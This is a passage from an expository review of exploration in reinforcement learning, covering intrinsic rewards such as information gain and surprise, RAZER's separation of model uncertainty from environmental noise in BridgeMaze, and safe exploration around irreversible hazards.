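Planning without any exploration bonus doesn't seem to be enough either. In four simpler mazes, where the agent had to move a point to a goal, a planning agent that sought only the task's reward did little better than a standard agent. Only the agent that combined planning with information gain solved both mazes with the robot ant.

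The bonus needs planning, probably in part because it keeps changing. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) points out that information gain depends on the data collected so far. By the time an agent without planning has learned that a place earned a large bonus, the bonus there has shrunk. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause report a related failure, in which most algorithms distinguish the two uncertainties when learning a model but ignore the distinction when choosing a policy, and so explore too little.

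A budget of 1,000 steps strongly favors planning, though. Caron and colleagues expect agents without it to need many more steps to cover as much of the state space, so the test shows that planning saves data but leaves open whether the other agents would eventually succeed. Planning also takes more computation, which may not be worthwhile when data are easy to collect.

In theory, uneven noise should hurt the entropy agent in particular. That agent's successes did drop from 10 to 8, while the information-gain agent's rose from 17 to 18, but changes this small could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between the two rewards is much stronger. If they were equally good, a gap as wide as 18 to 8 would occur about once in 450 experiments, and one as wide as 17 to 10 about once in 25.

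The large gap under uniform noise is odd, because the two rewards should differ only by a constant there. Caron and colleagues suggest that errors in the networks' estimates distort the entropy. The constant may also matter, because a run ends when the car reaches the top. If the entropy bonus stays positive and outweighs the penalty for each step, the agent collects more reward by never finishing.

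The location of the noise also makes the uneven version a rather poor trap. An agent drawn to noise would seek high speed, which the car needs to reach the hilltop. A stricter test would put the noise off the route to the hilltop.

### Gaussian processes, deep kernels and ensembles

Caron and colleagues used another 50-state chain to check how much an agent loses by relying on an ensemble. A Gaussian process gives an exact formula for its remaining uncertainty, but the computation needed to train it grows with the cube of the number of observations. A deep kernel reduces this computation by compressing the inputs with a neural network before applying a Gaussian process. The researchers reduced it further by fitting both to a small set of representative points.

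Agents that planned with Gaussian processes or deep kernels did only slightly better than agents that planned with ensembles. All three types explored the chain more efficiently than PPO agents without planning, including one rewarded for prediction error and one rewarded for information gain after the fact. Caron and colleagues conclude that ensembles give a reliable enough signal for exploration.

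That conclusion may not hold in places with noise. The description of the 50-state chain doesn't mention any, and MAX also explored its chain faster without the random end state. A longer chain of 100 states doesn't show whether the conclusion holds with noise either. The main text calls that chain noisy, but the appendix, which gives the detailed setup and is probably right, says twice that it had no added noise.

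On the longer chain, the planning agents visited every state in about 150 steps, even though the far end is 98 moves from the start and the first ten steps were used only to collect data. They could be this fast because "go right" has the same effect in every state, so after a few successes a model can predict that it will work in states the agent has never visited. Shyam and colleagues had prevented this shortcut by swapping the actions in about half of their states.

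### An alarm and a colorful display

A reward that fades won't keep an agent watching noise forever, but the agent may still miss evidence it could have collected. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies this by working out which policies maximize each reward. It does not address whether an agent could learn those policies.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on. Each time the agent presses a button in play mode, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a color that depends on a fair coin flip. In both modes, display steps alternate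 with alarm steps, when the agent can hear whether the alarm rings.

The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the colors. It assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

A short calculation shows why a reward for surprise favors the display. The table gives average rewards in nats, with surprise again defined as −ln p.

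| Source of reward | Surprise, inspection | Surprise, play | Information gain, inspection | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup signal | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |
| All alarm steps together | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Each display step | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Each color gives the agent 0.693 nats of surprise, the same as a fair coin flip. Ten display steps give 6.93 nats, five times the 1.386 nats of information the agent can gain about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that the surprise reward favors play no matter how much the agent discounts future rewards.

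Some rewards favor the display for other reasons. A bonus for rarely seen symbols favors it whenever the agent plans to collect the bonus for at least 64 steps, because the active display shows a greater variety of symbols. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being able to influence what it will observe, favors playing with the display because the buttons control the digit. That preference doesn't depend on noise, so an agent could filter out the random colors perfectly and still skip the inspection.

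The information-gain reward for the display is zero. Both modes eventually yield 1.386 nats, but inspection yields half of that immediately. An agent that discounts future rewards at all, or counts only a fixed number of steps, will therefore inspect. If it sums its rewards forever without discounting, the two modes tie.

### Information about what?

These results concern information about whether and when the alarm will ring, which is a fixed fact. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward for information about the current state can behave very differently. An agent that watches a fair die being thrown gains ln 6, or 1.79 nats, from seeing which face comes up on each throw, even though it learns nothing new about the die. Information gain therefore protects an agent from noise only if it measures information about lasting features of the environment.

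How a reward measures changes in belief also affects what an agent chooses to learn. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that can either learn four random bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain favors learning all four. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possible answers, learning all four bits at once earns 15/8, while learning three separately earns 1 per bit, for a total of 3. The agent then prefers to learn less, because it is rewarded for three belief updates instead of one.

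### When maximizing information is enough

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the records they leave, independently of any reward. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, its record is enough to simulate the other's to any desired accuracy in every possible world. A "world" here is one way the environment might work.

An agent that inspected can simulate the record of an agent that played by copying the alarm signals and generating the display's colors with coin flips. An agent that played can't simulate the inspection's record, because after any finite silence the alarm might ring later or never, and the agent's record is the same in both cases. Any rule it uses to guess the inspection's answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases. Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration, even when the total information gain is equal.

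The tie arises because information gain is an average over possible worlds. As the silence continues, the agent's probability that the alarm will still ring shrinks towards zero, and so does its average uncertainty. But there is always some possible world in which the alarm has yet to ring.

Their theorem on information-based rewards rules out such ties when the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite and the agent gives every world a positive probability. Under these conditions, any strict improvement in exploration increases the total undiscounted information gain. If some available policy can simulate all the others, then a policy maximizes information gain if and only if it can do the same. Like the consistency result, this theorem requires the true world to be among those the agent considers. It also requires exact beliefs, which a neural ensemble doesn't provide.

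Viteri and colleagues prove more generally that, for an unlimited number of worlds, there is a score that increases with every strict improvement in exploration. They construct it by listing possible records and penalizing a policy for its errors in simulating each one. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but no general algorithm can compute it.

They tested simplified versions of the score against the Brier reward on 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds each. The Brier reward gives an agent credit for squared changes in belief and has the same guarantee as information gain when the number of worlds is finite. With three-step planning, the version that minimized average simulation error beat the Brier reward on 18 problems, tied on two and lost on two. However, they designed parts of this comparison after inspecting the problems, and their approach never beat the Brier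 reward in an earlier test.

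## BridgeMaze: exploring unknown ground while avoiding a windy bridge

In the tests so far, noise could waste an agent's time but couldn't hurt it. Noise can hurt the agent in BridgeMaze, a small world that Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) built in *Mind the Uncertainty*. The agent has to cross a field of lava by one of three bridges, and random gusts of wind sweep across one of them. A good agent would explore bridges it doesn't know and avoid the one it knows to be windy, so it can't rely on a single measure of uncertainty. RAZER, the planning method they first presented in a 2022 conference paper, steers the agent toward model uncertainty and away from environmental risk.

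### Three bridges over lava

The agent is a cube that starts on a platform on the left and has to reach a platform on the right. The upper bridge is the longest and has walls. The lower bridge is shorter and has no walls, but the air there is calm. The middle bridge is the shortest, and the wind across it changes strength and direction at random every five simulation steps.

An agent that can't yet steer should practice on the upper bridge, where walls make its mistakes harmless. The lower bridge is dangerous only because the agent doesn't know exactly how the cube responds to its actions. That danger shrinks with practice, so the agent should use the lower bridge once it can steer straight. The middle bridge is dangerous because of wind, which remains however much the agent practices. The agent should learn how strong the gusts are and then avoid that bridge, unless a fast crossing is worth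 the risk of falling.

### What RAZER builds on

RAZER extends PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planning method that Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS trains an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a variance around it.

To judge a plan, PETS simulates it with 20 "particles", which are imaginary copies of the agent. At each step, every particle draws its next state from one network's forecast. The plan's score is the total reward along the way, averaged over the particles:

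score = (1/20) × sum over particles of the particle's total reward

PETS samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, samples new ones near those, and repeats. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. On a simulated running task, PETS needed 8 times less data than soft actor-critic, a leading method without a dynamics model, and 125 times less than PPO.

Because the score is an average, PETS rates a plan with a certain moderate outcome the same as a gamble with the same average. PETS also doesn't reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar places. Chua and colleagues pointed out that model uncertainty could direct exploration but left this to future work.

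Depeweg and colleagues had meanwhile given each uncertainty its own weight. Besides the entropy split, they used a version based on variance, which is easier to apply to costs. For the cost c at one step of a plan:

variance of c = variance across models of the average cost + average across models of the cost's variance

The first term after the equals sign measures model uncertainty, and the other measures environmental risk. Their planner then minimizes:

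expected cost + sum over steps of √(β² × model uncertainty + γ² × environmental risk)

The user chooses β and γ, and no single value of γ suits every task. Depeweg and colleagues tried many combinations on two simulators, using a fixed record of past operation, to find policies with low cost and little mismatch between predicted and actual costs. On a benchmark that imitates an industrial plant, the best trade-offs came from ignoring environmental risk (γ = 0). On a wind turbine simulator, they came from penalizing it heavily (γ = 7.5), probably because turbulence raises a turbine's costs.

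Because β is squared, this formula can penalize model uncertainty but never reward it. That makes sense for a fixed dataset, since an agent that can't collect more data gains nothing by entering unfamiliar territory, and its plans there are likely to rest on errors. A RAZER agent collects its own data, so it can benefit from exploring such territory.

### Separating the wind from the ignorance

RAZER simulates plans with the same kind of ensemble and particles as PETS. Two particles may end up far apart because of random wind or because they use networks that disagree, so their spread mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Vlastelica and colleagues separate the two uncertainties with two calculations.

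For environmental risk, RAZER ignores how far apart the particles are. It takes the variance that a network predicts for each particle's next step and averages over all B particles:

noise = (1/B) × sum over particles of the predicted variance

For model uncertainty, RAZER simulates the plan again without any random draws. Each network follows its own average predictions, and RAZER measures how much the networks' outputs differ at each step:

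model uncertainty = variance across networks of the predicted averages + variance across networks of the predicted variances

The last term covers networks that agree on where the cube will go on average but disagree about how strong the wind is. They still have something to learn. (The sum is slightly awkward, since a variance of distances is in square meters and a variance of variances is in meters to the fourth power. How much each term counts therefore depends on the units.)

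The following table uses invented values to show what this achieves. The values are standard deviations of the cube's sideways movement in one step, and they leave out the variance of the variances.

| Place | Noise | Disagreement | Total spread | Noise minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bridge, well known | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Middle bridge, well known | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
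| Upper bridge, never tried | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.40 |

An agent that saw only the total spread could barely distinguish the windy bridge from the untried upper one. It would never try the upper bridge if it avoided spread, and it would keep returning to the windy one if it sought spread. The last column shows the term a planner would add to its cost if it penalized noise and rewarded disagreement with equal weights. This term steers the planner toward the untried bridge and away from the windy one.

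The table holds only if the networks predict the right amount of noise for a bridge they have never seen, and they may not. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values away from the training data. Vlastelica and colleagues limit it to a fixed range, but their limits for BridgeMaze still allow standard deviations from about 0.007 to 7.4. If the networks wrongly predict noise near the upper limit, the agent could avoid a calm bridge. Agents that subtract predicted variance from their curiosity reward have the same weakness.

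### The planning cost

RAZER adds three terms to the expected cost that PETS minimizes:

total cost = expected task cost + w₁ × sum of √noise − w₂ × sum of √(model uncertainty) + w₃ × number of steps at which P(forbidden) > δ

The sums run over the steps of the plan. The designer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and specifies the forbidden region, such as a fragile object the robot must not touch. P(forbidden) is the predicted probability that the agent is in that region at a given step, and δ is the highest probability the designer will tolerate. If w₃ is very large, the planner almost always chooses a plan that stays within this limit, if it can find one.

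Computing P(forbidden) exactly would be slow, so RAZER fits a bell curve to the particles at each step and calculates how much of the curve lies inside the forbidden region. This assumes that the region is a box and that the state's dimensions vary independently.

### What the agent explored

Vlastelica and colleagues first tested the bonus while the agent was still learning. They divided the maze into a grid of bins and measured how much of it the agent had visited, with five runs for each setting. PETS found the lower bridge, kept using it, and then visited almost nothing new. RAZER covered more of the maze as they raised w₂ from 0.005 to 0.05, and it explored well beyond PETS's route.

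They argue that the agent must separate the uncertainties or it would get stuck at the middle bridge. The argument is sound in theory, but the curves don't test it, because they only compare agents that have a bonus for model uncertainty with one that has no bonus. A test would need to include an agent with a bonus for total spread, since that is the agent the wind should trap.

The curves also don't show how often the agent fell into the lava. By the end of training, the model had enough data from every part of the maze, so the agent must have collected some on the windy bridge. The agent would need another way to learn about the wind in settings where a mistake is permanent.

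### Why PETS fell

For the second test, both planners used the same model, trained on data from an exploring agent with w₂ = 0.05. PETS reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. RAZER's success rate rose with the penalty for noise, up to 96%. When the penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious that it moved very slowly.

The difference is far too large to be chance, even though 96% was the best of several settings. It's less clear that treating the two uncertainties separately caused it. The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the goal, or −1 if the step ends in the lava, so the expected reward already accounts for the danger of falling. A planner that averaged correctly over the wind would give risky plans a worse score without any extra penalty for noise.

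With only a few particles, though, PETS may average a plan's outcomes incorrectly. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of ending in the lava. The chance that none of 20 particles falls in is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In BridgeMaze, the planner samples 128 plans per round and keeps the best ten. If all 128 were this risky, about 16 would look safe by luck, enough to fill all ten places. Keeping the best-looking plans makes the problem worse because it favors those whose particles happened to miss the gusts.

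Vlastelica and colleagues similarly say that PETS sometimes finds a chance to cross the middle bridge, whereas RAZER doesn't rely on sampling to detect noise. The networks predict high variance on the bridge whether or not any particle falls.

Sharma and Precup (2026) propose another fix, which doesn't penalize noise, in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*. They split variance in much the same way, then recombine the two parts for planning. They restrict the form of the learned value function so that a formula gives its exact average over the forecast, without sampling. They explain that sampling works worst when only a narrow band of states is valuable, as at the edge of a cliff, because which action looks better then depends on a few lucky or unlucky samples. In their experiments, the exact calculation stayed stable as they added noise to the observations, while planners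 that used samples or only the average prediction got worse.

So RAZER's penalty may partly compensate for poor averaging. Running PETS in BridgeMaze with several hundred particles would show how much of the gap between 58% and 96% remains.

### A runner, a robot arm and a leaning robot

Vlastelica and colleagues tried RAZER on three more tasks, of which only Noisy-HalfCheetah used a learned model. In this version of the Half Cheetah running task, random disturbances begin when the robot's speed exceeds 6. Without the penalty for noise, the planner mostly did not account for the disturbances, so the robot sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than with the penalty. The networks started from scratch and had been trained on only 45,000 steps by the end, so the penalty can help even while the model is still imperfect.

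They also gave the runner a virtual ceiling at a height of 0.3 and a large cost for rising above it. RAZER broke this rule much less often than PETS, which had the same cost for violations. (The effect of δ is unclear. According to a figure caption, violations became rare as δ increased, but in the formula a higher δ tolerates more risk.)

In the other two tasks, copies of the simulator, including its noise, replaced the learned networks. In the first of these, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table, and noise along part of the route could loosen its grip. RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only where there was no noise. It dropped the box in fewer than 20 of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. In the third task, a four-legged robot called Solo8 had to lean forward to reach two targets without touching a fragile object. RAZER almost always avoided the object, unlike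 PETS, but tracked the targets slightly less accurately.

These results show that the penalty and the safety limit work when the planner knows the true odds. They can't show whether RAZER separates the two kinds of uncertainty in a learned model, because every copy of the simulator has the same dynamics, which leaves no disagreement between copies to measure.

### One limit for both uncertainties

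The safety limit deliberately doesn't separate the uncertainties either. Vlastelica and colleagues write that separation is "neither required nor desirable" there. They are right for a single crossing, since a 10% chance of falling is equally bad whichever uncertainty it comes from.

As with coins A and B, the two bridges differ only over repeated crossings. If gusts blow the agent off one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of falling at least once in ten crossings. If there is instead a 10% chance that the bridge is broken, the chance of ever falling stays at 10%, because one safe crossing shows that the bridge holds. A limit on the risk of each step either allows both bridges or forbids both, although the unknown one is much better for an agent that will cross often.

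The limit also applies to each step separately. A plan with a 0.9% chance of disaster at each of 30 steps meets a 1% limit, but if the risks are independent, it ends in disaster 24% of the time.

A less visible problem is that RAZER's settings reassign each particle to a random network at every step, an option that Chua and colleagues call TS1. This can hide persistent disagreement between the networks. Suppose each network expects the cube to drift sideways at its own steady rate on an untried bridge. These rates average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 cm per step, and the edge is 50 cm away on either side. If one of the networks is right, the cube's position after a 30-step plan without corrections has a standard deviation of 60 cm. If that position follows a bell curve, the chance of going over the edge is about 40%.

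Particles that keep switching networks drift left at one step and right at the next, so much of the movement cancels out. Their standard deviation after 30 steps is only 2 × √30, or 11 cm, so the chance of passing the edge is about 1 in 200,000 and the plan would meet the limit. The agent replans after each step and could correct much of the drift, but the limit is meant to apply to the plan as it stands.

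Chua and colleagues also offer TS∞, in which each particle keeps the same network throughout. This preserves the 60 cm, since a network that predicts a push to the left will keep predicting it. RAZER's bonus avoids the cancellation because it comes from the simulation in which every network follows its own predictions. The planner can therefore reward the agent in full for the networks' disagreement, even though that disagreement barely counts toward its safety limit.

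### A bonus for unknown dangers

Even with accurate probabilities, the bonus and the limit conflict, as in the example of the coin that might break the agent's arm. If half the networks predict that an untried bridge will hold and half predict a fall, the bonus is at its largest, but the limit should rule out the plan.

The limit doesn't protect the agent from a danger that none of the networks predicts. If the training data contains no gaps in bridges, all five networks may predict solid ground and disagree only about how fast the cube will slide. The plan then stays within the limit, and the agent earns a bonus for walking towards the gap. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues note that an ensemble isn't guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs.

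Reversing the sign of the bonus isn't a good solution. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that model uncertainty can be a reason to gather information or to restrict what the agent does, and that too much pessimism prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would reduce its uncertainty. An agent that always avoided model uncertainty would never step onto the lower bridge, so it would never learn that it can cross safely.

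*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) resolves the conflict by using different models for safety and exploration. The agent keeps track of all dynamics models that are still plausible. It follows only policies that are safe under all of them and that return it to a known safe region. Within that restriction, it plans optimistically, choosing one plausible model under which it would reach informative states. If the real system behaves differently from that model, the agent learns from the difference.

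In BridgeMaze, such an agent might go onto the lower bridge only as far as it could be sure of getting back, then go farther as its predictions improved. However, it can't reach a safe region if every route there passes through states it can't yet show to be safe. The method also assumes that the plausible set includes the true dynamics, which five networks trained on the same data don't guarantee.

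### Variance is not harm

RAZER's penalty for noise, like PRIME's, does not depend on whether the noise does any harm. Wind on the walled upper bridge would add the same penalty as equal wind on an open bridge. Vlastelica and colleagues call this perhaps the most questionable of their choices. They assume that noisy places are hard to control and therefore worth avoiding. They also want a measure that stays valid when the task changes, and one based on the task's cost function would not.

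Depeweg and colleagues measured the variance of the cost instead. This removes the penalty for harmless gusts, but it doesn't measure harm either. The table compares three measures, with a cost of 10 for falling into the lava, −10 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else.

| Wind | Spread of the next position | Standard deviation of cost | Average cost in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
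| Gusts between two walls | high | 0 | 0 |
| Gusts that blow the agent into the lava one time in ten | high | 3 | 10 |
| A steady wind that always blows it into the lava | low | 0 | 10 |
| Gusts that carry it to the goal one time in ten | high | 3 | 0 |

The spread of the position is high for three of the four winds and low for the deadliest. The standard deviation of the cost is the same for a one-in-ten disaster and a one-in-ten stroke of luck, and it is zero for the steady wind because its outcome never varies. RAZER and the method of Depeweg and colleagues would still account for the steady wind's harm through the expected cost. Only the last measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), separates the two dangerous winds from the other two.

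*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures environmental risk as the variance among only the worst predicted returns, which ignores variation among good outcomes. But if the worst outcomes are all equally bad, their variance is zero, so this measure can miss a disaster that is certain to happen.

Variance from model uncertainty is also a poor guide to harm. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that had to cross a 10 × 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot sensed distances with 32 laser beams, so it couldn't see everything around it. Its planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps each. Wang added different penalties to the planner's cost function and kept the planner and dynamics model the same. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in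 a collision.

| Penalty on | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision risk predicted by a small network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Short predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Short predicted distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalizing disagreement made the robot prefer predictable places, which in narrow corridors were often close to obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only 0.11. Using disagreement to pick which of two states had a collision would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for the network trained on collisions.

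The rise from 26% to 34% is a difference of 16 collisions and could be partly chance, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. The success of the distance penalty is not very surprising, since a collision is by definition a distance of zero. The planner still needs the dynamics model to predict distances along each candidate path. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in position can suddenly make the outcome much worse. In smoother, fully visible environments, penalties on disagreement work more as intended.

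In BridgeMaze, harm comes suddenly at the edges of the bridges, but the agent observes the full state. Wang also tested a penalty on model uncertainty, whereas RAZER penalizes predicted noise. Wang recommends testing whether a measure predicts harm on held-out cases before using it as a safety penalty, and that check would suit both.

### Separate tests for the two uncertainties

In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) separate the two uncertainties and link the noise to harm. Their robots use a safety filter called a control barrier function, which adjusts the robot's commands to stop it approaching a hazard too quickly. Cautious filter settings can make the robot slow, while aggressive ones may leave it so close to an obstacle that the filter permits no action.

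While the robot is moving, the program samples many possible settings. For each one, an ensemble of four networks predicts a safety loss, which rises as the robot comes closer to breaking the filter's rules, and the time the robot will spend moving slowly. A setting then has to pass two tests:

1. The networks must agree closely enough. Kim and colleagues set the threshold from 200,000 simulated runs, so that at least 95% of runs in familiar conditions pass.
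2. The average of the worst 1% of predicted safety losses must stay below a fixed limit. For a bell curve, this average is the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations. All four networks have to predict a value below the limit.

Among the settings that pass, the program picks the one with the least predicted slow movement. So it uses model uncertainty to decide whether to trust a prediction, and environmental risk matters only as far as it makes a bad outcome worse. The program would count a guaranteed disaster against a setting, even with no variance, but would not penalize harmless noise.

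Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each of four simulated systems, among 24 to 60 obstacles. There were no collisions.

| System | Reached the goal | With fixed cautious settings | With fixed aggressive settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 93.6% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| Drone in two dimensions | 96.7% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Drone in three dimensions | 99.7% | 14.7% | 46.4% |
| Car-like vehicle | 93.4% | 3.6% | 0% |

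With no collisions in 1,000 trials, the true rate for each system is probably below 0.3% under the same conditions. The guarantee behind the first test limits how often the program rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one on which the networks happen to agree. If no setting passes, the program falls back on more cautious settings, which are not guaranteed to be safe. The program also has no bonus for exploring, since the networks finish learning before the robot sets out.

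These numbers don't measure how much each test contributes. Fixed settings can't adapt to the situation, so the comparison in the table mixes the benefit of adapting with the benefit of handling uncertainty well. The main experiments also compare two versions of the method, but each version uses both tests, and they differ only in how the networks represent the obstacles.

In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained a controller to decide how long buses should wait at stops when traffic and passenger numbers vary randomly. The original design had separate terms for environmental risk and model uncertainty, and an earlier title of the paper described it as disentangling them. Controlled experiments then traced an improvement in reward to using the average of the controller's ten networks' value estimates instead of the lowest, which had been far too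 pessimistic. Adding the term meant to represent noise made the results worse in all three training runs. Zhang and colleagues now write that their results do not support a claim to have statistically identified the two uncertainties.

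## Hazards that cannot be undone

An agent that falls into the lava in BridgeMaze gets another attempt and can use the fall as data about the wind. Irreversible traps pose a different problem, because the observation that would teach the agent about the danger also ends its learning. A robot that falls off a real bridge, for example, may not get another attempt.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good outcome without a further assumption. Most theory assumes that every error is recoverable. Other common assumptions are that the agent has prior knowledge of the danger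 or that it can get outside help.

### Two corridors

Suppose an agent can take either of two corridors. In corridor A, each step carries a known 1% chance of permanent failure. In corridor B, the chance is also constant, but the agent doesn't know it. Its belief about that chance is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet counts in eFeX. This is as if the agent had started with counts of one failure and 99 safe steps, so its average estimate is also 1%.

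Each safe step in B adds one to the 99, so the chance of surviving n steps is 99/100 × 100/101 × …, which simplifies to 99/(99 + n). In A, the chance is 0.99ⁿ.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the first step | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of surviving 10 steps | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Chance of surviving 100 steps | 36.6% | 49.7% |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 9.0% |
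| Estimated chance of failure per step after 100 safe steps | 1% | 0.5% |

The corridors are equally dangerous for one step, like coins A and B for one toss. Over longer distances B is better because it may be nearly harmless. The agent assigns a 50% probability to B's risk being below 0.7% per step, and an agent tends to survive if the risk is that low.

An agent that maximizes expected value and must walk 100 steps chooses corridor B. To see that B is better, it has to plan with its full belief about the risk. If it uses only the average risk of 1% per step, it gives both corridors a 37% chance of success. If the agent may also stay at home, its choice depends on how much a success gains and a failure loses. If the two are equal, even B has a slightly negative expected value, so the agent stays at home.

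A worst-case agent takes A, which has a known 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The agent is about 95% sure that B's chance of trapping it is below 3% per step, so it might plan for 3%, which would leave a 5% chance of surviving 100 steps with B.

A curiosity-driven agent takes B for a bad reason, because nearly all the information it expects to gain comes from a failure after which it cannot use that information. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a formula for how much each outcome would change a Beta belief. On the first step into B, a failure would provide 0.418 nats of information and a safe step only 0.00005. Weighted by probability, the total is 0.0042 nats, about 99% of it from failure. Corridor A offers no information. A corridor with the belief Beta(1, 9), where the average danger is 10% per step,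 would offer 0.042 nats, making it ten times as attractive to the agent as B and ten times as dangerous.

Another problem affects any agent that learns only from its own steps. While it is alive, its estimate of the danger in B can only fall. If the true chance is 3%, about 22% of agents reach step 50, and all of them then estimate it at 0.67%. These estimates are correct given what the agents have seen, and they are right on average over all possible corridors. But in an unusually dangerous corridor, no surviving agent sees the evidence that would raise its estimate.

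### Staying where return is possible

A cautious agent might explore only where it can get back. Standard exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other state and so can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly home after a crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines a plan as δ-safe if the agent could be recalled at a random time and still get home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both the randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

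The average forecast isn't enough to check whether an agent can escape a trap. If a door is equally likely to be one that always opens or one that never does, the average forecast gives each push a 50% chance of working, so ten pushes seem almost certain to get the agent out. In fact, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. RAZER's safety limit had a similar flaw because its simulated particles could switch networks at every step.

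Checking the definition exactly is too hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. They replace it with a stricter condition that a computer can check. The agent plans with the average forecast p, but pays a penalty for each state and action:

penalty = sum over next states s′ of the average of max(0, p(s′) − P(s′))

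Here P(s′) is the probability of s′ in one possible environment, and the average runs over all the environments the agent considers possible. If the agent knows these probabilities, the penalty is zero, no matter how random the outcome is. The penalty therefore measures only model uncertainty, while environmental risk enters through p.

In corridor A there is no penalty, and the condition gives the correct figure of 90.4% for ten steps. In corridor B the penalty of about 0.0073 per step lowers the guaranteed figure to about 83%, although the true chance is 90.8%. An agent that required a guarantee of 90% would accept ten steps in A and refuse them in B. The guarantee holds, but it makes the agent prefer known dangers to unknown ones that are no worse.

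Caution can improve exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it permanently. They measured how much the rover reduced the entropy of its map, which is its uncertainty about the terrain. Without a safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and entropy fell by 3,214. With one, entropy fell by 7,680 at a safety level of 98%, 12,660 at 90%, and 35,975 at 70%. A rover that applied the 98% level only to its average forecast did as badly as the one with no safety condition.

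These figures come from one patch of terrain and depend on the rover measuring heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel consider learning about a place before visiting it critical for safety, which is impossible in corridor B. Their agent also replans after every step and applies the safety level to each plan, so the risk adds up over many trips, as it does under RAZER's per-step limit.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a method in which an agent starts from a set of states known to be safe and works outwards, trying only actions that it has inferred to be safe and that leave it a way back. The method covers only environments with finitely many states and deterministic transitions, so it does not address environmental risk.

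### Why trying everything ends badly

Some theorists have asked for much more than a safe return. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must, with probability 1, eventually perform as well as any agent could from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could describe. An agent can meet this standard even in an irreversible trap, because no other agent could do better from there.

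Cohen and colleagues prove that even this goal is dangerous if the environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. They call this loss incapacitation.

The proof begins by showing that such an agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gave up some course of action after n tries. Some possible environment is identical up to that point, but one more try there leads to maximal reward forever. The agent wouldn't be optimal in that environment, so it can't stop at any n. If each try also has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends towards zero as n grows. The same would happen in corridor A, where ε is 1%, if the corridor never ended.

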